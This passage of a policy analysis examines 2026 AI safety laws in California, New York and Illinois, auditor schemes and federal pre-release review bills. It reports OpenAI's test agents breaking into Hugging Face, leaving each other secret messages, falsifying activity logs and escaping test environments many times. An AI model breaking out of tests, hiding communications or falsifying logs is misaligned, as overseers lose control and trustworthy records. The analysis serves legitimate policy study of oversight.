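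The office itself may prove more important. Large developers fund it, so it doesn't have to depend on the state budget. It can also write rules, including new reporting and publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency. It could probably use this power to make developers disclose the token budget and number of attempts behind each dangerous-capability evaluation. Outsiders could then see that company B's test was weak, though the office probably couldn't order the company to run a better one.

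### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation of violating SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model along with its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), a type of document that the law accepts as a release report. OpenAI treated the model as High capability in biology but found that it did not reach that level in AI self-improvement. It was the company's first model at the High level for cybersecurity.

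The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's new AI safety law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The framework required safeguards to prevent models with high cyber risk from deceiving their developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true abilities. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

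OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in proxy tests, and that its internal experts agreed. But it conceded that its framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy.

The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work, and that the company should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, the advocate who later criticised Anthropic's new policy, did not think the wording was ambiguous. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the potential violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 only requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it.

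Whether OpenAI broke the law therefore depends partly on an evaluation that OpenAI chose, ran and judged itself. SB 53's good-faith exception covers only statements, so it wouldn't excuse a failure to follow the framework. Ambiguous wording is a better defence, since the attorney general would first have to establish what the company had promised. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. California does not appear to have fined OpenAI or anyone else under SB 53 since then.

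Disclosure let the Midas Project compare two public documents and find an apparent contradiction, which OpenAI had to explain within days. But the group couldn't examine the autonomy tests, and under SB 53 only the attorney general can seek a penalty in court.

### An attack that nobody had to report

In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

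Under SB 53, a critical safety incident usually involves death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The only other kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Such deception doesn't count if it happens during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

The Hugging Face attack arguably met this last condition. METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. The exception for evaluations may not apply, because OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, not their willingness to deceive the company. The state would still have had to show that this deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, which is hard to do for an attack that hurt nobody. Cal OES told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make every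 cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is sensible as a general rule, but it is odd for a law about models escaping control to exclude one of the clearest examples so far.

New York's RAISE Act gives developers a fifth of the time that California does to report a critical safety incident. The shorter deadline wouldn't have helped here, because both laws define the term the same way, and a developer can decide that an attack like this one doesn't meet the definition.

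Much of the other reporting is confidential. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers can submit incident reports and internal-use summaries, both of which are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual report on incidents, using only anonymised and combined information. SB 53 does not require a public report on the internal-use summaries, so outsiders can't tell whether companies are submitting them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

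OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. A duty to report such conduct would have covered the Hugging Face attack. In 2024 OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Wiener believes SB 1047 would also have covered the attack.

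### Eight minutes of revenue

Reuters, citing a source, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July 2026. A company earning $65 billion a year takes in SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million in about eight minutes. A developer just above California's $500 million revenue threshold takes in that amount in about 17.5 hours. The EU's maximum penalty of 3% of annual turnover would be about $1.95 billion on turnover of $65 billion. Annualised revenue scales up a recent period to a full year, so for a fast-growing company it overstates the turnover that a regulator would use.

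One skipped test could lead to several violations, though SB 53 doesn't explain how to count them. If a company skipped a test it had promised and then claimed to have followed its framework, the attorney general could probably allege two violations. The maximum penalty would then be $2 million in California, or 16 minutes of revenue. In New York it could be $4 million, because a second violation carries a higher penalty.

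These sums are too small to deter a large developer that stands to gain from skipping a test. If the state catches one violation in four, the expected penalty in the earlier two-developer model is at most $250,000. If skipping the test lets the developer release an AI model one week sooner, and this raises its revenue for that week by only 1%, it gains $12.5 million, fifty times the expected penalty.

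### What a breach can cost beyond the fine

A company accused of unsafe testing can also face claims under laws much older than SB 53. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment.

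The Unfair Competition Law's penalties are small as well. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI reportedly told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, though the court could count violations differently.

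The other remedies could cost far more. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones. SB 53's enforcement section provides only for civil penalties. If a product brought in a tenth of a company's $65 billion in annual revenue, a court order taking it off sale for a month would cost the company about $540 million in revenue, more than 500 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation.

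The investigation behind a lawsuit also burdens the company. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI before he sued, as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The number of incidents in the complaint suggests that officials learned more by questioning the company than through the reporting duty. Officials still want more information, and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that, according to Bonta's office, OpenAI hadn't answered the office's detailed questions.

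Private groups can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law. Four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under it in November (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). A published framework could give such plaintiffs a detailed list of promises to compare with a company's conduct. It also makes a breach easier to explain to customers, insurers and investors, who may care more about the breach than the company does about a $1 million fine.

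No court has ruled on the state's claims. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI has a point about fairness, since Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems. But this doesn't rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled the public.

The lawsuit could also affect evaluations. One objection in the complaint is that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from models during experiments and training. Evaluators often have to do the same, so if a court treated the removal itself as the problem, developers would have a reason to run weaker tests. An order requiring sealed environments and live monitoring would reduce the danger and limit the tests far less.

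### Is disclosure the right place to start?

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point, because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The record so far partly supports this argument. A token budget would have become outdated as quickly in SB 53 as in the EU's code. California could also put its law into force about three months after the governor signed it, whereas the EU waited for standards for high-risk AI. Most large developers already had safety frameworks, so California only had to make them binding.

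Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also see SB 53 as a first step. They write that lawmakers risk entrenching bad rules if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions, and government bodies then verify the companies' claims.

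The report identifies three things California still needs to do: strengthen the organisations and methods that evaluate models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It leaves California to decide how much detail frameworks should contain. Since finishing their work on the report, one contributor has moved to Cal OES and another to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. All three organisations have a direct interest in the law, but the report's criticisms would not obviously benefit any of them.

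California can fix some of these problems more easily than others. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027 and could close the gap for a rich laboratory with no revenue. But the annual review doesn't have to cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which caused the trouble in 2026, so lawmakers would have to take that up themselves. Any improvement could also be temporary, because federal law overrides SB 53 where the two conflict. Bonta's office has opposed three federal attempts to block state regulation of AI.

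Verification is the weakest part of the scheme. SB 53 doesn't give Cal OES the power to inspect a model, repeat a test or demand the full results behind a summary. The attorney general can investigate, but a prosecutor's office is poorly equipped to notice that a biology test used too little elicitation. Both states require large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. A developer that used none can say so and still comply with the law, unless it promised outside evaluation in its own framework.

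## Audit laws in Illinois and California

Illinois has tried to add the verification that California and New York left out. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. In September, California passed two laws about the auditors. The Illinois audits do not begin until 2028, and California has until 2028 and 2029 to set up its schemes.

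### What an audit adds to a test

An audit examines how a developer tested its model for dangerous capabilities and how it used the results. The auditor checks whether the developer ran the evaluations it promised, ran them well and reported the results truthfully.

The first check mostly involves comparing records. If a company promises in its framework to make ten attempts at each cyber task, with 100 million tokens per attempt, an auditor can check the test logs to see whether it did. The auditor can also use the logs to catch a misleading report. Suppose a system card reports three successes in ten attempts, but the company actually made thirty attempts and published the ten with the fewest successes. Every number in the card would be correct, but readers couldn't tell that twenty attempts had been left out.

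Judging whether a company tested well is much harder. An auditor may have to decide whether the testers tried as hard as a realistic attacker would, which takes much the same expertise as running the test. The Midas Project could not see the autonomy tests behind OpenAI's disputed decision on GPT-5.3-Codex, but an auditor could have examined them.

Developers sometimes fall short of their own rules. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic found that one round of evaluations was late and some elicitation techniques were missing. The public learned of this only because the company looked for lapses and chose to publish them. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the Illinois act with earlier laws that rely on developers' own documents and compliance claims.

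### What Illinois requires

The act covers the same large developers as California's SB 53 and copies most of that law's duties, including the published safety framework and the release report. The main addition is the audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls a significant step beyond the other two states' laws.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier-model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the fee can't depend on the findings.

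The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The act provides for access to "materials" but doesn't expressly give the auditor a right to run new tests on a model. An auditor who doubted a biology test result might therefore have to rely on the company's records of it.

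The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied and describe any material deviations, with the reasons for them. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for them have real authority. The report has to explain the audit's methods and disclose conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it.

The audit covers the section of the act on frameworks, release reports, summaries of internal-use assessments and honest statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the company reported them all. The omission is strange after the break-ins of 2026. It is also inconsistent with another part of the act, which lets developers comply with an equivalent federal rule instead only if that rule requires audits of incident reporting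 as well.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer makes the redactions itself. It can remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. METR can comment publicly on Anthropic's redactions, but the act gives auditors no such right, and a confidentiality agreement could prevent them from commenting.

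State officials may not see the full report either. They can ask for access, but the developer can still apply the permitted redactions. The act exempts unredacted reports held by officials from public records requests, so lawmakers apparently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through an investigation. It would have been simpler to give the attorney general the full report from the start and redact only the public version.

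These requirements still go further than the White House accord, which doesn't require external auditors to publish anything. The six companies that signed the accord agreed to hire those auditors by the end of 2026, which gives them a year of practice before Illinois's audit requirement takes effect.

### What happens after a bad audit

An audit can't block a release. If the auditor finds that a developer didn't follow its framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The same maximum penalties apply to a developer that skips the audit. According to the National Law Review, only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and private parties can't sue under the act.

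In the earlier model of two competing developers, an audit raises q, the chance of getting caught. This should deter developers from skipping tests, but even if they were certain to be caught, the expected penalty for a single violation would be at most $3 million. A developer that gained $12.5 million from an early release would still profit after paying it.

The penalties might also lead a developer with several breaches to hide to refuse an audit. Three breaches of its framework could cost it up to $7 million if the auditor found them, while refusing the audit could cost up to $1 million as a first violation. However, the missing report would be obvious and would give the attorney general good reason to investigate. The publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine. The state or private groups could also use an auditor's signed finding in a lawsuit under other laws.

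### California regulates auditors but requires no audits

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. The laws govern who may call themselves an AI auditor and on what terms, but neither requires a frontier developer to hire one.

SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that have shown expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and choosing methods to assess them. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria and the procedures for suspending an organisation. Applicants must submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. They can accept market-rate payment from the companies they assess, but not payment that depends on the result. Once designated, they report every year on their methods,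 funding and any governance changes that affect their independence.

The law expressly doesn't require developers to use one of these organisations or undergo an audit, but it does give them a modest reason to do so. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though not conclusive.

Early versions of the bill offered developers much more. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the March 2025 version as giving developers civil immunity for harm from models that a designated private body had certified. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes a draft under which courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the other side proved otherwise. Either rule would have created strong demand for certificates. But developers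 would also have wanted the most lenient certifier, and people injured by a badly tested model would have had less chance of compensation. Lawmakers were right to drop the protection while there was no agreed standard for certifying models.

AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registrants must provide information including any accreditations, the standards they apply and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The state publishes this information and collects complaints. It can remove an auditor for breaking the rules, after giving it a chance to respond.

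Registration under AB 1405 doesn't show that an auditor is competent, because firms don't have to pass a test before they register. They do have to assign people with the right skills, keep their records for ten years, and give the audited company a report that includes the limits of the audit and any material gaps in the evidence or access they received. Such a report would be useful for dangerous-capability evaluations. For example, it could state that the auditor saw the scores from a biology test but not the full transcripts. However, the law doesn't require anyone to publish the report.

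Illinois requires audits but has no process for approving auditors in advance. California is creating such a process but does not require frontier developers to use it. In Illinois, an auditor could cite a California designation as evidence of its competence, though perhaps not in time for the first audits, because California's criteria are due on the day the Illinois audit requirement takes effect and its registry is due a year later.

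### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion with very different degrees of confidence, for example if one auditor read documents the company selected and the other interviewed staff and checked the raw data. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) to show this difference.

At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can comment mainly on a particular system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine more of the company, including its internal use of models, its security and how it makes safety decisions. At the highest level, AAL-4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything significant.

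AAL-1 matches best practice in January 2026, when the paper came out, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for frontier AI in general. They think the most advanced developers should aim to reach AAL-2 soon. That level requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader assessment of risks across the company. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and want the leading companies to help pilot them.

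Auditors need deeper access as the level rises. The paper's list includes a model's internals, its training process, governance records, staff interviews and records of how the company allocated its computing power. The computing records could help an auditor verify a test. Ten attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens each can use up to a billion tokens, so the auditor could check whether the company had used roughly enough computing power to run the tests it described.

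Such records are commercially sensitive. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly. An auditor who relied on such a summary would first need to know that the company hadn't influenced the tool.

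The Illinois act doesn't specify an assurance level. Its audit resembles AAL-2 in covering the whole company's controls, but an auditor could satisfy much of the act by reading documents. METR's employee-level access to Anthropic seems to go deeper than AAL-1, which suggests a company can offer more access when it wants to. But METR's published reviews have covered only some of the dangers, and Anthropic could end the arrangement.

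Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could carry out audits or certify products, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions, so they have a direct interest in a larger market for this work. But they also know better than most people how much companies currently withhold, and the paper's claim that the top two levels aren't feasible yet does little to help them sell audits.

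### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A developer in Illinois will choose its own auditor and can choose a different one the next year, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't remove this incentive. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five years. It could lose $8 million in future fees by writing a harsh first report, even though no single payment depends on what it finds.

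The ban on financial interests may also be too narrow, because the act doesn't define the term. It clearly covers an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but it may not cover one that earns several million dollars a year consulting for the developer.

AB 1405 is stricter on this point. It bars audits by anyone with a business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Auditors also can't assess work they designed or carried out for the same client, so Irregular, for example, could not audit the cyber tests it ran for Anthropic. The law also bars people from auditing work they were responsible for as employees of the company in the previous 12 months.

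The rules are weaker for auditors who move to the company they audited. An earlier version of the bill would have banned them from taking a job there for 12 months after finishing the audit. The final law prohibits seeking or accepting such a job only while the person is working on the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead of those in the law.

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies in either direction, public disclosure of financial relationships, and standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they assess. Illinois could go further by choosing the auditor itself and charging the developer. The state already bills large developers for the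 cost of administering the act, so it wouldn't need a new way to collect the money.

No AI audit law has been in force long enough to show which of these remedies works. But contract terms clearly matter, because OpenAI had the right to block some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol. Brundage and colleagues also observe that developers typically grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

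### Who has the skills

Nobody seems to have published a count of the organisations that could do this work today. At least seven outside organisations tested or reviewed OpenAI's or Anthropic's systems in 2026 or agreed to do so: METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research, Transluce, Goodfire, SecureBio and Irregular. Most specialise in a few dangers or methods, so it isn't clear that any could audit a whole company alone.

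Apollo is using six people for four months, or two person-years of work, to assess one group of risks at OpenAI. If eight developers each needed four assessments of that size every year, the work would occupy roughly 64 full-time specialists, nearly twice the staff of the European Commission's evaluation unit. Checking a company's records should take less work than a new assessment, so the real number could be lower, but many of the people with these skills already work for the developers.

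Independence rules reduce the supply of auditors further, because the most experienced evaluators have often helped to design or run the tests that need auditing. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations form consortia or subcontract work to each other. They also propose a tiered accreditation programme with separate endorsements for specialties, so that an organisation could be accredited in biology, for instance, without showing that it understands cyberattacks.

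The Illinois wording allows an auditor to contract with technical experts. This could bring in large accounting firms, which have the skills and staff to examine internal controls. It could also let an audit firm satisfy the law with one or two outside specialists and a checklist. The published list of people involved in each audit should help outsiders distinguish thorough audits from minimal ones, unless the developer redacts it.

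Registration fees could keep small evaluators out. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports an official estimate that an earlier version of the auditor scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The enacted law allows the state to recover its reasonable costs through registration fees. If 20 auditors registered and split a $5 million cost equally, each would pay $250,000 a year, a large sum for a non-profit. With 500 registrants, each would pay $10,000. The registry isn't limited to frontier AI, so the number of registrants may be closer to 500.

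MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start gave people about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. About a year of that remains. Delay was the right choice, because requiring audits immediately would probably have led to weak audits or a queue for the few capable organisations. But the extra time helps only if somebody uses it to train auditors, and the Illinois act doesn't fund any training.

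### What the auditor checks against

An Illinois auditor has to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards cover how to gather evidence and document a conclusion. They don't specify how many attempts a cyber test needs, or how well a novice using a model has to do in a laboratory before the model counts as dangerous.

The auditor will therefore have to judge the developer against its own framework, so a company that promises little can pass easily, as it can under SB 53. Publishing the audit report might make matters worse, because customers could take it as evidence that the model is safe.

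According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards for auditors. A minimum standard would have covered compliance with California law, and an advanced one would have rewarded systems that substantially exceeded it. The enacted law replaces the commission with working groups, which the Government Operations Agency must convene and which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. The agency will use their advice to identify standards and develop criteria for auditors.

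A full set of standards in 2026 would probably have been premature. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show that competent auditors could disagree about the same model just because they counted cheating differently. But some standards for conduct could already work, and adopting them would make a developer's framework easier to audit. If a developer promises to keep full logs, hold back part of each benchmark for the final score and give outside testers 20 business days, an auditor can check all three promises without deciding what score is dangerous.

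Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors set their own metrics and criteria instead of only validating the methods a company has chosen. This would help when a company's framework is undemanding, but it would give a private auditor a lot of discretion. The paper proposes a supervisory body with government-approved standards, which would limit that discretion. Until such a body exists, the annual reports from California's designated auditors should at least let lawmakers compare the auditors' methods.

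### Several releases before one audit

The Illinois act requires a developer to hire an auditor annually, but it doesn't specify when in the year or set a deadline for the report. Suppose a developer releases a model in January 2028, hires its auditor in December and receives the report at the end of March 2029. The developer then has 30 days to publish, so the public might first read about the tests 15 months after the release. By then the developer could have replaced the model several times. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

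A late audit still has some value. Staff who know an outsider will read their logs have a reason to run the promised tests, and the auditor may find a fault in the company's procedures that would have affected the next model. But a late audit can't help people the first model has already harmed, and nobody can recall the weights of an open model after finding that its developer skipped a test.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine slow-changing matters, such as governance and safety culture, in periodic deep assessments. A major release or a serious incident would trigger an additional review, and automated monitoring would track changes to systems already in use. Each finding would be valid only while stated conditions held. For example, a conclusion about a model's cyber abilities might expire when the developer trained the model further or gave it new tools.

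There is some evidence that faster reviews are practical, since METR's staff at Anthropic no longer have to negotiate access from scratch for each model. But even METR's two reviews of the company's August risk report came about two and three months after the report. An auditor could catch a bad test before release only if it worked while the developer was still testing and the developer waited for its findings, and Illinois doesn't require developers to wait.

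## Proposals for compulsory review before release

Under the Illinois act, a developer can release a model long before an auditor has looked at its tests. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wants developers of the most powerful models to wait for a government review before release. Other proposals would let the developer choose the release date but allow officials or a judge to stop a dangerous model. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

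### Up to sixty days with the NSA

Gottheimer announced the American AI Security Act on 18 September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. The news site MeriTalk reports that the Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Intelligence Committee.

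A New Jersey congressman has proposed requiring companies to give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information about their training, safety tests and release plans. The agency would check whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help somebody build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, plus a single 30-day extension, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. To be sure of launching on 1 June, a company would therefore need to submit its model by 2 April.

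If the model completed a long simulated attack, as Claude Mythos Preview did on UK AISI's network, the NSA might recommend filtering cyber requests more strictly or limiting access to vetted users. The company could generally launch only after carrying out the recommendations, but it could also launch if the government missed its deadline. A substantial modification to the model would require a new review.

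Like Executive Order 14409, the bill assigns the review to the NSA, but it makes the review compulsory and extends it to weapons. Sixty days is enough time for automated tests and expert red-teaming in biology, but not for a trial with novices like the one in 2025. The bill also does little about break-ins during tests, because the NSA reviews a model only before its release.

The effect of compulsory review depends on what counts as a substantial modification. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about 11 weeks after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. If every update like this needed a review of up to 60 days, the company could have a model under review most of the time. A narrow definition would avoid this, but a developer could then make a model much more dangerous through a series of small, unreviewed updates.

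The rule on missed deadlines is harder to judge. It prevents the government from blocking a model by doing nothing, but a dangerous model could then reach the public because the NSA was short of staff or its test environment had failed, as Irregular's did in 2026. A safer rule would let the company release an unreviewed model only to vetted users until the review was finished.

A stricter bill, S. 2938, has been in the U.S. Senate since 2025. It would create an evaluation programme in the Energy Department and ban anyone who had not complied with the bill's requirements from deploying advanced AI systems. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of violation, whereas SB 53's is at most $1 million per violation.

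### Audits, emergency orders and a judge

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released on 4 June 2026 by Jay Obernolte (a California Republican) and Lori Trahan (a Massachusetts Democrat), would rely more on private organisations. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, CAISI would license "independent verification organizations" to audit developers with more than $500 million in revenue. These auditors would check whether a developer had followed its safety framework and whether the framework was good enough, while the Illinois auditor only has to check the first. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the audits would take place twice a year. The draft would allow fines of up to $1 million a day and injunctions against violations, but its summary lists no power to suspend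 a model because it is dangerous.

The two sponsors added such a power when they turned the frontier-model part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. They introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees the same day.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The strictest duties apply to developers that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each must hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months on whether the company's precautions are adequate. The standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier also reviews internal use of models. It sends each report to the government and the developer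 at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate the wording first.

A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A developer served with a provisional order has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. The provisional order expires within 45 days of being served unless the Secretary replaces it with a final one, which requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew the final order only with a new finding. A company that disobeys an order faces a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who willfully disobeys one faces up to ten years in prison.

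The American AI Security Act requires developers to get permission before releasing a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets the government order a halt only once it has learned of a danger and can prove it. That is a disadvantage with an open-weight model, since an order can't recall copies people have already downloaded. But the government can intervene at any stage, including during training. The FRONTIER Act also makes "loss of control" of a model a reportable incident in its own right. Under that rule, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack within 72 hours, though California's officials thought SB 53 did not require a report.

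Anthropic's draft bill would make it harder for the federal government to stop a model. According to the summary in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would have to test their models, and outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review the developers and their models. The department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that there was a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend the model. Anthropic has an interest in this last rule because the administration made it disable its newest models in June.

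| Proposal | Who tests or checks | Who can stop a release | Effect on state law | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Auditors licensed by CAISI | A court, by an injunction against a violation | Overrides laws on AI model development for three years | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | An independent auditor every year; for the largest developers, also a licensed verifier | The Commerce Secretary | Overrides duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, with no end date | In committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
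| Anthropic's draft | The developer, and evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, at the department's request | Overrides some laws on the same three subjects | Private draft |

### Whether stricter state laws survive

Under all three proposals, federal law would preempt (override) some state laws. Congress can set a ceiling, which stops states from demanding more than federal law does, or a floor, which lets them demand more but not less.

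The draft Great American AI Act would override for three years any state law that specifically regulates the development of AI models, but would let states regulate their use. A document from Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Twelve days after the draft's release, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. One signatory, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, argues that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

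The FRONTIER Act would override state law on fewer subjects, but permanently. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas. A state could argue that its existing law isn't "new", though the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. As introduced, the bill sets no delay for preemption but gives developers a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors, so for part of that year a developer might have no enforceable duty to follow a framework.

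Trahan has since changed her approach. On 19 November she released an outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the full text was still unpublished ten days later. Someone would have to decide which law is more protective, which can be difficult. Illinois can impose up to $3 million for a repeated violation, while the FRONTIER Act's transparency and audit section allows up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. The Illinois maximum is therefore higher if a repeated violation lasts two days, but lower if it lasts a week.

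Industry argues for a single national rule because companies can't easily follow 50 different ones. On a panel Keith reports on, Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, said that inconsistent rules are particularly costly for smaller businesses and that states may define AI products differently. This worry is reasonable for AI law in general, but it carries less weight for catastrophic risk, because New York and Illinois copied most of California's text and their laws' main duties apply only to very large companies. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued on the same panel that Congress should identify the strongest state protections and match them nationally.

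### What a power to block would add

A compulsory review removes the commercial reason to skip tests, because developers can't sell an untested model. In the earlier example of two competing developers, this makes testing the better choice for both, even without a fine.

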